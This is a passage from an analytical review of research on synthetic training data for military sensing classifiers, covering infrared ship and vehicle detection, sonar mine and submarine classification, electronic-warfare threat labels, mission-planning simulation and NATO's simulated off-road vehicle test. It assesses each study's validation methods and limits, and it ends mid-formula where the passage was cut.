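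10 ships × 9 sets of temperatures × 360 headings × 3 angles × 10 distances = 972,000 images

The simulated images had a blank sea and sky. During training, another program filled these areas with waves, clouds, icebergs, oil platforms and coastlines cut from ordinary photographs and converted to greyscale.

The team trained the detector YOLOv3 on these images and tested it on a real long-wave video of a frigate sailing along a cluttered coast. Its best F1 score was 0.42. The team then added 8,343 photographs of the ten ship classes from the internet to the training data. These photographs had no bounding boxes, so the detector learned only the type and class of ship from each one. Adding them raised the score to 0.50. When the team randomly altered the brightness of the photographs to make what it calls pseudo-infrared images, the score rose to 0.96, with a precision of 0.991 and a recall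 of 0.932.

A colour photograph contains no information about temperature, so the detector can't have learned from the pseudo-infrared images which parts of a ship are warm. The images probably helped because they showed real ships, with bow waves and rigging that the 3D models lacked, and because their random brightness kept the detector from relying on any particular pattern of light and dark. Westlake and colleagues say only that the detector seems to have learned features missing from the simulated images. A small number of real images made a similar difference to TNO's vehicle detectors.

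Only the version that scored 0.42 was trained entirely on synthetic data, although the paper's discussion says that synthetic data were the only source of training examples. Real infrared images also somewhat influenced the simulation, since the team used images from the same type of camera when designing the random temperatures.

The test used one video of one frigate, in which successive frames look much alike, and the scores ignored whether the detector named the right type or class. The precision of 0.991 therefore means that the detector found that ship on that coast with few false alarms, but it doesn't show that a missile could tell a frigate from a ferry. The reported scores are also peak values, apparently the best reached during training, and a developer without real infrared images would not have known when to stop training.

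### A validated simulator is not a validated detector

The CUBI and barrel trials test whether a simulator predicts temperatures or infrared signals correctly. Packard and colleagues compared only temperatures, leaving out reflections, blur and noise. MSG-181 came closer to covering the complete image, but it was meant to support decisions rather than train detectors.

A simulator that passes such a trial could still produce poor training images. Its plates may have the right temperatures while the 3D model has the exhaust on the wrong side. The engineer may have simulated only summer afternoons, or the simulated grass may be so smooth that any texture reveals a vehicle. A trial with a metal cube in measured weather would not expose these faults, but each could make a detector fail. A CUBI also has no engine, so it cannot be used to test how well the simulator predicts the heat of a tank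 that has been idling for an hour.

Training images can also be useful without accurate physics. The pseudo-infrared photographs that helped the ship detector so much would fail any thermal validation.

The British experiment also shows how misleading a test on synthetic images can be. On the training data, all three versions of the detector had a precision above 0.98 and a recall above 0.92, so their F1 scores were about 0.95 or higher. On the real video, they scored 0.42, 0.50 and 0.96. The simulated images alone would have given developers no reason to prefer the version that worked. A test on new simulated images would have been fairer, but with the same ships and the same flat sea it would probably have missed the same faults. NATO's SET-311 symposium produced a caution about both training and checking a component on synthetic imagery.

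### Choosing what to change by looking at the detector's mistakes

If accurate physics does not guarantee a good detector, developers need another way to decide what to improve in the simulated images. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) uses the detector's errors as a guide. The team came from the Alan Turing Institute in London and the US Army Research Laboratory.

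The study used real mid-wave infrared videos of eight vehicle types, recorded by the US Army at distances of 1 to 2 kilometres. The real training images showed the vehicles in two opposite ranges of heading, each 40 degrees wide, and the test images showed them at right angles to these. The researchers supplied the missing headings with 9,000 images made in the game engine Unity, using free 3D models from the internet. They set the brightness of each surface by hand to look roughly like the real images. They used only night-time images so that they did not have to simulate sunlight.

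To find out what the detector relied on, they used a method called SHAP. It covers random parts of an image about a thousand times and calculates how much each part contributes to the detector's score for a class. The resulting map shows which areas led the detector to classify a vehicle as a BTR-70, for example.

The detector often mistook a civilian off-road vehicle for a BTR-70, a Soviet-designed personnel carrier. The maps showed that it was relying on the warm bonnet, which from some angles appears in the same place as the BTR-70's hot exhaust. When it identified the vehicle correctly, it relied more on the rear. The simulated vehicle had a shiny body with reflections that the real one lacked. After the researchers made the body duller to match, the number of these mistakes fell from 57 to 24.

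The detector also misclassified the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun as a BTR-70, because both have a hot patch near the rear. This time the researchers made the simulation less realistic by darkening the gun's engine panel.

| Training images | mAP at 0.5 overlap, unseen headings |
|---|---|
| Real only | 0.900 |
| Real + original simulated images | 0.946 |
| Real + more realistic off-road vehicle | 0.957 |
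| Real + less realistic anti-aircraft gun | 0.957 |
| Real + both changes | 0.961 |

Darkening the engine surprisingly helped. A detector trained on images of guns with cold engines could easily learn to associate a hot patch with the BTR-70, and then misidentify the real guns in the test images, whose engines are hot. The researchers attribute the improvement to the detector learning to rely less on the patch and more on other parts of the gun. The 9,000 real training images, in which the engines were still hot, may have kept it from associating hot patches with the BTR-70.

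The table averages four training runs, but the gains from the changes are small, at most 1.5 points. The researchers also computed the maps from test images and measured the improvement on the same test set, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other images. They did not report results for random changes to the 3D models. The first gain, from 0.900 to 0.946, is more convincing. The researchers checked that it did not come simply from having more images, and it required only an ordinary simulation of headings missing from the real data. Even so, the training and test images showed the same kinds of vehicles and came from the same army recordings, all made at night.

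The study suggests that an engineer can choose between variation and realism separately for each part of a vehicle. TNO's experiments with rendered photographs left open which of the two to favour. Choosing part by part takes a lot of manual work. It also requires real infrared images of each vehicle to show where the detector goes wrong, so it would be of little help when a laboratory has only a 3D model.

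### Simpler simulations in 2026

Several studies from 2026 simulate infrared images without a full heat calculation. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes a set of 20,000 synthetic scenes for detecting drones from the ground. The team collected 2,000 background images from the web and used FLUX, the same generator that TNO trained on vehicles, to make infrared-like backgrounds. It then made several low-resolution scenes from each background and added noise to some of them. The paper acknowledges that FLUX was designed mainly for visible images. FLUX can imitate the look of an infrared sky, but it doesn't calculate heat, so it can't predict how the same scene would look two hours later.

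Another approach is to convert colour images, which are plentiful, into infrared ones. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) trains converters on pairs of colour and infrared images from three public datasets. It compares adversarial networks and diffusion models with a simple conversion to grey, then tests the resulting vehicle detectors on real infrared images from other datasets. The comparison with grey images is important because random changes to the brightness of photographs were enough to make the British ship detector work, and a converter trained on thousands of infrared images should at least do better than such simple methods.

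*Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) has the most informative design of these. The team paired colour renders from Blender with a simplified thermal model that gives each mine one of three materials (painted metal, bare metal or plastic). It made 16 training sets with different shares of real and synthetic images, trained two detectors on each, and tested all 32 trained detectors on the same 1,320 real images, taken at drone altitudes of 5 to 20 metres. The sets that range from all real to all synthetic are equal in size, so each synthetic image replaces a real one. TNO and the Turing Institute team added synthetic images to a fixed number of real ones, which shows whether the synthetic images help but not how many real images they could replace. Three materials may be enough for a mine, which has no engine and few parts, but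 a tank with a hot exhaust, rubber road wheels and a crew inside would need more.

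## Simulated sonar targets placed in recorded and modelled seas

Navies use sound to search for bombs buried in harbour mud, because cameras can't detect them there. An active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, and records the echoes. At low frequencies, some of the sound also enters the seabed.

Recordings of real mines and bombs are scarce, partly because a navy usually finds only one mine per encounter (Bouwman, Ecclestone and colleagues, 2024, *Synthetic side-scan sonar data for detecting mine-like contacts*). Sonars have also improved so much that older recordings are less useful for training. An uncrewed underwater vehicle often can't send its data to an operator, so it has to recognise targets by itself.

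TNO has tried placing simulated bombs in recordings of a real seabed, and it has also simulated whole seas.

### Two dummy bombs in a real seabed

TNO's Mine Underground Detection system is a synthetic aperture sonar that searches harbours and other inshore waters for objects on or under the seabed. It forms images in the same way as synthetic aperture radar. In field experiments it recorded two dummy bombs, NL-REF and NL-CYL. NL-REF is a water-filled aluminium cylinder with an internal structure, measuring 0.5 by 1 metre. NL-CYL is solid aluminium and measures 0.3 by 0.6 metres.

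Heslinga and colleagues describe how the team used finite-element models to produce more views of these objects. Such a model divides a cylinder into small pieces and calculates how each piece moves and pushes its neighbours when a sound wave arrives. The model captures both the reflection from the surface and the ringing of the metal. A pulse makes the cylinder vibrate at frequencies that depend on its size, material and contents, and the cylinder keeps emitting sound after the first echo.

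The team varied the cylinders' heading and burial depth, the sonar's downward angle and the sediment (sand or mud). It added more than 1,000 simulated echoes to recordings from the real sonar. This meant the team did not have to simulate the background, as with vehicle signatures inserted into radar measurements of countryside.

The classifier then learned to separate the two cylinders from clutter, using 400 to 500 clutter samples from real recordings. Every training target was simulated and all the clutter was real, which creates a risk of shortcut learning. A network could score perfectly in training by distinguishing simulated from recorded data, and it would then classify a real bomb as clutter.

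Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, looked at how easily a network can make that distinction. They worked in air, moving a loudspeaker and four microphones along a rail past plastic balls, because they could control everything in a laboratory. They also simulated the same scenes and trained fourteen small networks to tell the simulated images from the measured ones. From each network's AUC, p, they calculated a fidelity score:

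α = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

α is 1 when the network does no better than chance (p = 0.5) and 0 when it always tells the two apart (p = 1). An AUC of 0.9 gives an α of about 0.47.

With the balls on a bare board, the networks separated simulated from measured images almost perfectly. When the researchers added the same kind of measured rough background to both, most networks separated them less well, although the simulated balls were no more accurate. Inserting targets into real backgrounds therefore probably makes networks less likely to rely on the shortcut, but α still fell well short of showing that the targets were realistic. Only a test on measured targets can show whether TNO's classifier avoided the shortcut.

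### The same echo as an image and as a map

TNO had 72 measured images of NL-REF, 15 of NL-CYL and 153 measured clutter samples for this test. It gave the classifier the echoes in two forms.

One was a spatial image, in which each point's brightness shows how much sound came back from it. The imaging program assumes that later sound comes from farther away. If the cylinder rings for a millisecond after the first echo, the ringing appears as a smear reaching about 75 centimetres behind the cylinder.

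The other form was a map of frequency against viewing angle, called multi-aspect acoustic colour. Its brightness shows how strongly the object returns each frequency at each angle. A rock and a water-filled cylinder of the same size may look similar in an image but resonate at different frequencies, so the map contains clues about what the object is made of. If the sonar covered every angle, turning the object should mostly shift the pattern along the angle axis. In practice the sonar covers a limited range of angles, so the map shows only part of the pattern and changes much more when the object turns.

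A classifier trained on the images did only slightly worse on measured targets than on simulated ones, while one trained on the maps did substantially worse. Heslinga and colleagues conclude that the sim-to-real gap depends on the information the classifier uses to separate targets from clutter. The gap can't be a fixed property of the simulator, because the simulator and the aluminium cylinders were the same in both cases. A developer told that a sonar simulator has high fidelity should therefore ask which form of the data was used to check it.

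### Noise or errors in the ringing

The TNO researchers attribute the difference to noise. They found that the images had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the maps, so the target stood out more clearly. Forming an image adds up echoes from many positions, which reinforces sound from the target and partly cancels random noise. The images also had lower entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. A bright blob on a dark background has low entropy, and a classifier can still recognise it if some simulated details are wrong.

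This is plausible, but two forms of data are too few to establish it, because they differ in much more than noise. The maps also depend more directly on the ringing, which is hard to simulate exactly. Small errors in the modelled internal structure or in how firmly the mud holds the cylinder could shift the pattern.

American work on lobster traps gives some support to this second explanation. Park, Williams and colleagues, in *Utility of modeling and simulation in data-starved scenarios*, chose the traps because their recordings contained so many of them. The first simulated traps were too perfect, so the team bent the wires by up to 2 centimetres to imitate wear. The change was noticeable in the images but especially obvious in a representation that breaks them down into spatial frequencies. This representation is closely related to TNO's maps.

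If noise is the cause, TNO should make the noise in its simulated maps more like that in the measured ones, which takes little work. If the simulated ringing is wrong, TNO needs better models of the bombs. It could help to decide between the two explanations by adding noise to the images until they are as noisy as the maps, then repeating the test.

Much simpler physics may be enough for a classifier that needs only an object's shape. In *BLENDgänger*, Smith, Jaber and colleagues scanned real munitions, placed the 3D models on artificial seabeds in Blender and traced straight rays from a virtual echosounder. This produced a cloud of points in space, without any ringing. The team reports that networks trained on 1,000 such scenes performed well on real scans from two underwater vehicles with different echosounders. Those scans came from a controlled test bed with pebbles and debris, which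 is much less cluttered than a harbour, and the method can't detect munitions completely buried in mud.

Giving up the frequency maps would also remove a source of predictions that could be combined with those from the images. A US defence research project reported by SERDP-ESTCP combined predictions from several representations, networks and views of each object, and greatly reduced false alarms while still finding enough of the munitions. TNO's result suggests training the map classifier on more measured data and using simulation mainly for the images.

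### How much 87 images can prove

The TNO test used real targets, but it was small. If the classifier had recognised 14 of the 15 NL-CYL images, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to almost 100 per cent. If it had raised no false alarms on the 153 clutter samples, its true false-alarm rate could still be 2 per cent, which would mean 200 false alarms on the seabed with 10,000 harmless objects from the earlier example.

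These calculations also treat the 87 images as independent, although they all show the same two cylinders. TNO knew the cylinders' exact dimensions and materials, but nobody knows as much about a bomb that has rusted in a harbour since 1944, and such a bomb may resonate quite differently.

The lobster trap study had a larger test set, with 345 measured traps and more than 286,000 other measured objects from four American sites. Park and colleagues kept the number of traps in training at 400 and varied how many were real. They also trained networks on the same real traps alone to see whether the simulated ones helped.

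Training on simulated traps seldom improved the results. It helped small networks only when there were very few real traps, such as none or four, and it generally made large networks worse, perhaps because a large network can learn more of the fine details that a simulator gets wrong. TNO's rendered photographs of vehicles still helped when there were 24 real photographs per class. The researchers think that more accurate simulations would remain useful for longer. Their results are a reason to drop simulated targets once enough real ones are available, but are less discouraging for a new type of mine, of which a navy may have no recordings.

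### Eighty simulated seas

The water between a sonar and a submarine changes the echo. Sound bends where its speed changes with temperature or depth, and it reflects off the surface and the seabed, so an echo arrives along several paths. The same submarine can therefore give different echoes in summer and winter.

In *Evaluation of a machine learning approach for underwater target classification*, Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues (2024) simulated sonar echoes for low-frequency active sonar, which navies use to find submarines at long range. The target was a hollow steel sphere 10 metres across, and the clutter was a solid granite sphere of the same size. They calculated each sphere's echo from a formula, modelled its path through the water with a ray tracer, and added it to a simulated background of wind noise and seabed echoes.

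The team modelled four sea environments, three shallow and one deep, each with its own profile of how sound speed changes with depth. Combining these with four sediments and five water depths gave 80 seas. In each, the team simulated 12 sonar pulses with 100 spheres at distances of 2 to 15 kilometres.

The researchers then compared three ways of training a classifier for a particular sea: only on other seas, only on that sea, or on the other seas first with fine-tuning on that sea. The table gives the AUC of a convolutional neural network, the best of their three classifier types, when they left out one sound-speed profile at a time.

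| Sound-speed profile in the test | Other seas only | Test sea only | Other seas, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, constant speed | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Shallow, winter | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shallow, summer | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Deep | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Data from the test sea clearly helped, and fine-tuning was as good as or better than training on that sea alone. Some of that benefit may come from the scoring, because the team tested the classifier trained without local data on all sediments and depths together, but tested the others on each sea separately. Separate tests are easier if the best alarm threshold varies from sea to sea.

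The deep sea gave higher scores, probably because echoes along different paths arrive far apart in time there. The following example assumes straight sound paths, a sonar at a depth of 25 metres and a target 5 kilometres away. In water 100 metres deep, with the target at 50 metres, sound reflected off the bottom reaches the target only 0.001 seconds after the direct sound, so the two overlap. In water 2,500 metres deep, with the target at 1,000 metres, the delay is almost 0.9 seconds.

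Local data seem to matter most when the local sea is unlike anything in the training set. When Kuijf and colleagues left out a single water depth instead of a whole profile, performance often fell only slightly. At 1,500 metres, the network without local data scored 0.94, against 0.90 after fine-tuning, but its training had included depths of 1,000 and 2,000 metres. Their conclusion that classifiers do not generalise to unseen environments is therefore stronger than their figures support.

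The same programs simulated both the training data and the test data in this study, so the result shows transfer between simulated seas and is not direct evidence of transfer to a real one. The researchers acknowledge that their targets and seas lack the imperfections of measured data, but think this probably doesn't affect their conclusion that local data help. They may be right that local data help, but the size of the benefit could be very different in a real sea.

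The classifier may also have learned to recognise the pattern of reflections from an object close to the seabed without learning much about steel. The granite spheres were always one metre above the bottom, while the steel ones were at random depths. Such a classifier would still be useful for ruling out rocks, but it could mistake a submarine hiding near the bottom for one. Putting some granite spheres in mid-water, though unrealistic, would have tested this.

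### Simulating the local sea before a mission

The researchers therefore propose that navies simulate targets in the local environment. A ship would measure the sound-speed profile, look up the depth and sediment, simulate target echoes for those conditions and fine-tune its classifier on them. It could inject the echoes into its own recent recordings, as TNO did with the dummy bombs, so the background would be real. The computing should be manageable, since the experiment fine-tuned on at most 720 injected spheres from each sea.

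However, the team tested the classifier in exactly the sea it had trained on. A real crew would have to rely on a chart that may show silt where there is sand. Leaving the correct sediment out of the training data lowered the network's AUC by 0.08 to 0.13 compared with fine-tuning, which gives some idea of how much such an error could reduce performance. Kuijf and colleagues could have measured this directly by fine-tuning on slightly wrong seas, which would be the most useful next experiment that doesn't need a ship.

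Recent recordings might also contain an undetected submarine, which would be treated as background, like the overlooked vehicles in the Ukrainian drone footage. The crew would have no measured target to test the updated classifier on before relying on it, though an echo repeater lowered into the water could provide one. NATO's laboratory trained a classifier with such a device, and it also helped in other waters, so measured data can be useful elsewhere to some extent without local simulation.

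Updating a sonar classifier during a mission is practical. Naval Technology reports that Lockheed Martin and the US Navy did so in summer 2026 during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific. Two helicopters dropped floating microphones, operators on the ground labelled unfamiliar sounds, and an encrypted link sent the retrained model back. According to the company, one round took less than five minutes. But the system used passive sonar and learned from real sounds that people had labelled, so the trial provides no evidence that simulated echoes improve active sonar.

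Work on recognising submarines by their resonance was also still using simulated data in April 2026, according to the summary of a conference talk, UDT's *Exploiting low frequency resonance modes and scattering features to classify a submarine* (2026). TNO is well placed to go further because it conducts experiments at sea every year, according to its *Low frequency active sonar*. During one of these experiments, it could fine-tune a classifier on echoes simulated for that day's water conditions and compare it with the original on measured echoes from a known target.

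## Electronic warfare and mission planning, where little real data exists

In electronic warfare and mission planning, the right answer often depends on what an opponent will do, which researchers cannot measure in advance. The simulator may then supply both the training data and the correct answers for the test. TNO, by contrast, could test its sonar classifier on real echoes because it owned the dummy bombs.

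In electronic warfare, each side tries to find and jam the other's radars and radios while keeping its own working. An aircraft's warning receiver traditionally identifies a radar by comparing its pulses with a library of known emitters (devices that transmit). NATO countries share an emitter database called NEDB-SCORPIO. Daniel (2025), in *Canada hosts first post-pandemic NATO Electronic Warfare Advisory Group meeting*, reports that 50 experts from 21 nations and four NATO organisations met in Ottawa that September to work on the database.

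A library is useful only while emitters keep to the patterns it records. Many newer radars and radios generate their signals in software and can change frequency, pulse length and timing during an engagement. In the talk *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026), a consultant on AI for radio equipment, counts more than 1,000 adjustable settings in a single transceiver. She argues that exceptions, which robots seldom meet, are the norm in radio.

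Radio data is plentiful, but it lacks examples of the rare signals that may matter most. Haigh mentions streams of a petabyte a minute, but warns that a rare mode may be lethal before anyone has observed it more than once.

### Simulated engagements for NATO's SCI-326

The NATO research task group SCI-326 worked on how to judge the threat from radios and radars that change their behaviour, and published its report in 2025. It found no suitable datasets, so it generated engagement scenarios, computed the signals a receiver would record in them, and trained models on this simulated data.

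Judging whether a radar poses a threat is harder than identifying the radar. A radar that sweeps past an aircraft every ten seconds may only be searching, but if its beam stays on the aircraft, the same radar may be preparing to guide a missile.

One is the physics of the signal. In free space, the power that reaches the receiver is

received power = transmitted power × gain of both antennas × (wavelength / (4π × distance))²

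so halving the distance quadruples the power. Hills, rain and the receiver's own noise complicate this, but engineers can check the calculation in peacetime by flying a receiver past one of their own radars.

Someone also has to decide when the simulated radar crew stops searching and starts tracking, how it reacts to jamming, and which of these actions count as threatening. Flying past a friendly radar can't confirm these decisions about behaviour. A model could score very well on simulated engagements by learning them, even if they were wrong.

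### When the simulator writes the answer key

A study from outside NATO's programme shows how this can happen, because it publishes its assumptions in full. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features for Satellite Multi-Orbit Proximity Threat* (2025) describes 3,600 simulated scenarios in which a satellite is benign, covert or threatening. Each scenario lasts 144 minutes and consists of 864 steps of ten seconds. At every step, a jammer that is off may switch on and one that is on may switch off, with probabilities that depend on the class. Over time, the share of steps with jamming approaches

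share = chance of switching on / (chance of switching on + chance of switching off)

| Class | Chance of switching on | Chance of switching off | Share of steps with jamming | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.05 | 0.8 | 6% | 51 |
| Covert | 0.15 | 0.6 | 20% | 173 |
| Threatening | 0.5 | 0.15 | 77% | 665 |

The number of jamming steps varies by chance, but seldom by more than a few dozen. If the receiver can tell when the jammer is on, two thresholds are enough to classify practically every scenario. Fewer than 100 steps is benign, 100 to 400 is covert, and more than 400 is threatening. This classification doesn't require machine learning or depend on the satellite's orbit.

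A neural network would presumably learn this rule too. Its nearly perfect score would be valid for the simulation, where the programmer made threatening satellites jam most of the time. But a real opponent might listen for a month and then jam for two minutes at the decisive moment. The rule would classify that satellite as benign, because two minutes is only 12 steps.

Splitting the scenarios into training and test sets does not guard against a wrong assumption in the table, because both sets follow it. A researcher could learn more by changing the table for the test, training the classifier on satellites that follow these probabilities and testing it on quiet ones, much as TNO's sonar team left out one kind of sea at a time. A sharp drop in the score would show how much the classifier depended on the assumption, but not which assumption is right.

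### One battle for a Dutch training village

The same problem exists in mission planning, where a decision-support model might estimate how long an attack will take or which route is best. Heslinga and colleagues describe two ways to produce training data for such a model. A simulator can run during the mission, starting from the current situation, but this requires an accurate digital copy of the battlefield. It can also run beforehand on many different missions to train a more general model. In both cases, the simulator has to show realistically how events would develop from a given starting point.

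To judge a simulator's accuracy, researchers compare it with a "referent", the most accurate model available, which is usually a more detailed simulator. A good result then shows that the simpler simulator imitates the more detailed one, but it doesn't reveal mistakes about the enemy that both share.

TNO had better data from the Dutch exercise mentioned at the start. The log comes from the Mobile Combat Training Centre, a system of lasers and sensors that records positions, shots, hits and kills. The attacking Blue force entered the village of Marnehuizen over a bridge in the north-east and fought west from house to house. The log covers 20 hours and 96 participants, including vehicles and the defending Red force.

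The researchers built a much simpler simulation of this battle. The Blue commander sends each unit towards the Red force, and the unit must secure the nearest building on the way. Soldiers inside a building gradually fill a progress bar as long as no enemy is there. Soldiers on both sides fire at any opponent they see. The Red soldiers wander at random. A run ends when all the buildings are clear or no Red soldiers remain.

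The team could change three settings: how far away a soldier notices an enemy, how fast soldiers move, and how likely a shot is to succeed. It treated every combination as a separate simulator and trained a decision-support model on the data from each. The model was a straight line that predicts the remaining mission time from the number of houses already secured.

An invented example shows what can go wrong even here. Suppose that a force really needs nine hours to secure 30 houses at a steady pace, but the simulated soldiers are twice as fast. A model trained on the simulation learns

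remaining hours = 4.5 − 0.15 × houses secured

Its predictions are nearly always right on new runs of the same simulator, but in the real village, after 20 houses, it predicts an hour and a half remaining when there are three hours left.

### Did realistic movement improve the predictions?

TNO wanted a way to recognise a good simulator without training and testing a new model after each change. It tried "manoeuvre fidelity", which measures how closely simulated soldiers follow the paths of the real ones. A program matches the points of a simulated path with those of a recorded path so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of each match is roughly

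cost = (1 − α) × distance between the points + α × difference in time

With α at 0, only the route matters. With α at 1, only the timing does. A low total cost means high fidelity.

The researchers then ranked the simulators twice, once by manoeuvre fidelity and once by how well the models trained on them predicted the time remaining in the real exercise. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The coefficient was positive for every α they tried, so models trained on simulators with more realistic movement tended to make better predictions. It was highest when α was close to 0. Preliminary results with a second simulator also favoured low values of α, between 0 and 0.4.

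The route matters more than the timing, which is odd because the model predicts time. The researchers found that weighting timing heavily made the measure unsuitable, because lower fidelity then seemed to go with ever longer missions. A useful measure should also give a low rating to missions that end far too early.

The coefficients were also "quite low", according to the researchers, who attribute this partly to random events that can greatly change the course of a simulated battle. They leave open whether the measure is good enough to help developers. Their later statement that the quality of decision support is "directly related" to fidelity is too strong for these results.

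One exercise also can't show much about missions in general. The 96 participants provide plenty of data on how fast soldiers walk, but there is only one mission duration. Even that is not entirely clear, since the researchers describe a 20-hour battle but use nine hours as the actual mission time, perhaps because they left out pauses. They also looked for the best α on the same exercise they used to judge the predictions. If the company had attacked again the next day, it might have taken another route, and a simulator that copied the first route perfectly would have lost some of its advantage.

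More important for the circularity problem, none of the three settings changed the opponent's tactics. The Red soldiers wandered at random in every version, so the experiment couldn't show how much wrong assumptions about the enemy's tactics would harm the predictions. But it tested the models on people instead of on the simulators used to train them, so it could show that some simulators were worse than others.

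### What outside checks can catch

The easiest check is to ask experts. An infantry officer watching a replay of TNO's simulation would probably notice quickly that defenders don't walk casually around a village under attack. Experts are less likely to notice an error they share with the simulator's designers, who may have used the same intelligence reports or asked the same experts. Showing them simulated recordings without the labels and asking for their own judgement would help. If experienced analysts disagree with the simulator's labels about which radar is threatening, a model's score against those labels is little evidence of its accuracy.

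Exercise data shows how people and equipment behave in the field, including delays, wrong turns and radios that don't work. NATO has tried to make more use of such data, and the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2022 Highlights Report* covers a hackathon that applied AI tools to a large exercise dataset. Comparing a simulation with exercise logs would quickly show whether its soldiers clear houses twice as fast as they should. But the enemy in an exercise is normally played by colleagues, who know the same doctrine and face lasers instead of bullets. Exercise data is even more limited for electronic warfare, because a country that wants to keep its wartime radar modes secret won't use them where others can listen.

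Testing a model in a second simulator, built by another team, can reveal what is peculiar to the first. If the model does well in one and badly in the other, it has learned something that at least one of them simulates incorrectly. This test requires no real data, but Camus and colleagues needed measured images to establish which of two radar simulators was better. Both simulators used the same 3D models, so a truck of the wrong length would have been wrong in both. Two electronic warfare simulators based on the same intelligence assessment would likewise share any errors in it, even if separate teams wrote them. The second team should therefore start from different assumptions about the opponent as well as write its own code.

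Only data from past operations contain a real opponent. *Airborne Electronic Warfare in NATO*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the receivers on European aircraft as the key to collecting more electromagnetic intelligence quickly. It also recommends faster adoption of machine learning to keep up with rapidly changing digital threats, because the specialists who analyse signals and program the aircraft's threat data are scarce. Recordings from operations can show that an assumption is wrong, for example if a radar changes frequency in a way that the simulator never allows. They reveal less about intentions. If a radar crew tracked an aircraft and didn't fire, the recording doesn't show whether they were holding back, practising or out of missiles, so someone still has to guess the label. An opponent may also stop using a tactic after learning that others have recorded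 it.

Comparing the simulator with past operations and exercises is the most valuable of these checks, because it can show where the simulator differs from what happened. The other two are still useful when there are no recordings, mainly for finding mistakes early.

Haigh suggests that testers assess the learning process instead of one finished model, because her systems keep learning after deployment. Developers could train a large network beforehand and then freeze all but a small final part, which the system would retrain during the mission. Testers would measure how much data the system needs to learn something new, how well it handles unexpected situations and whether it can estimate its own confidence.

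This could reduce the circularity, because developers would not have to guess new radar modes correctly in advance. People outside the development team could invent a mode after training has ended, and testers could count how many pulses arrive before the system stops treating it as harmless. The test would still depend on how inventive the outsiders were, and a system that learns from a single observation could be misled by one deceptive signal.

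### Data for a war that has not happened

One argument for synthetic data at NATO's 2023 simulation conference was that only simulation can supply data for a conflict that has not happened. This is hard to dispute for training, because a planning tool that learned only from past wars would be badly prepared for a new opponent, and even a doubtful simulation may be better than no examples.

This argument supports using simulators for training but not for testing. If only a simulator can represent a future conflict, there is no way to confirm that it does so correctly. Tests on real equipment can check only part of the simulation. For instance, learned air-combat software has flown on real aircraft, which checks the simulated flying but not what an enemy pilot would choose to do.

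A laboratory can still make a narrower claim by validating the radio physics and walking speeds against measurements, then running the same model against several opponents that behave very differently. It could honestly report, for example, that the model is correct in 95 per cent of engagements if the radar crew follows its published doctrine and in 60 per cent if the crew holds its fire (these figures are invented). A commander could weigh the two cases using the intelligence available on the day.

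## NATO's simulated test course for off-road autonomous vehicles

The NATO research task group AVT-341 built a simulated driving test for uncrewed off-road vehicles. These vehicles have to cope mainly with soil, slopes, plants and obstacles. Engineers can measure these in peacetime, unlike an enemy's plans, so a simulated driving test should be easier to check against reality than a simulated battle. The AVT-341 test is meant to assess vehicles, not to produce training images, so an error in it could make a poor vehicle look reliable.

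AVT-341 followed an exploratory team, ET-194, and had about 70 members from 19 nations. One of its three chairs, Paramsothy Jayakumar of the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, explains in the public slides *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems* why the group had to start almost from scratch. Existing driving software did not handle unstructured ground, existing simulators had no driving software built in, and nobody had military scenarios ready to run.

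### A reconnaissance mission in 35 segments

In the group's scenario, Loyal Wingman, two crewed and two uncrewed vehicles leave a base, reconnoitre a route and return, trying to be seen and heard as little as possible. In the first phase they line up, form a column and leave through a chicane of barriers. The crewed vehicles then escort the uncrewed ones to the area of interest, the uncrewed ones investigate it, and all four return to base. Planned speeds range from 9 to 27 miles per hour (14 to 43 kilometres per hour).

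The group divided the mission into 35 segments, each with at least one difficulty. The course includes gravel roads, rocky ground, a steep incline, a ditch, tall grass, a pit of soft soil and another of soft organic soil. In some segments the vehicles must drive through narrow gaps or avoid a deer or another vehicle. In others they must find a crashed drone or detect a hostile one overhead.

Dividing the mission makes failures easier to interpret. An engineer can find a problem more easily after seeing a vehicle fail only in the tall grass than after learning just that it did not return. The scenario does not show how the platoon would behave under jamming, because the group assumed that the radios work whenever the vehicles have a line of sight and simulated them with an ordinary computer network.

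### From soil to steering command

The simulation runs in a loop. At each step it computes what the sensors would record from the vehicle's current position and sends this to the driving software. The software returns commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and the simulation calculates where these take the vehicle.

All of this requires a description of the terrain. The group's list of the data needed, PEGASUS+, covers the subsurface, the land surface, plants, roads, objects, moving agents, weather and communications.

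The main sensor is a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a cloud of points in space. The group modelled a common commercial lidar, including its errors. For example, a pulse may bounce off a shiny surface, hit a road sign and return the same way. The lidar cannot detect the bounce, so it registers a false sign behind the shiny surface. The model reproduces these ghost targets, as well as the distortion caused by the vehicle's own movement. At 27 miles per hour, a vehicle moves 1.2 metres during one sweep of a lidar that turns ten times a second.

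The camera model simulates a specific camera and lens. It bends straight lines as the lens does, reproduces the pattern of colour filters on the chip, and adds noise. The lidar model outputs data in the manufacturer's own format, which makes it easier to move the driving software, unchanged, to a real vehicle.

For the ground, the group used standard formulas from terramechanics, the study of how vehicles and soil act on each other. One gives the depth to which a wheel sinks under its load. Another gives the grip of each patch of the wheel:

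grip per square metre = (c + p × tan φ) × (1 − e^(−j/K))

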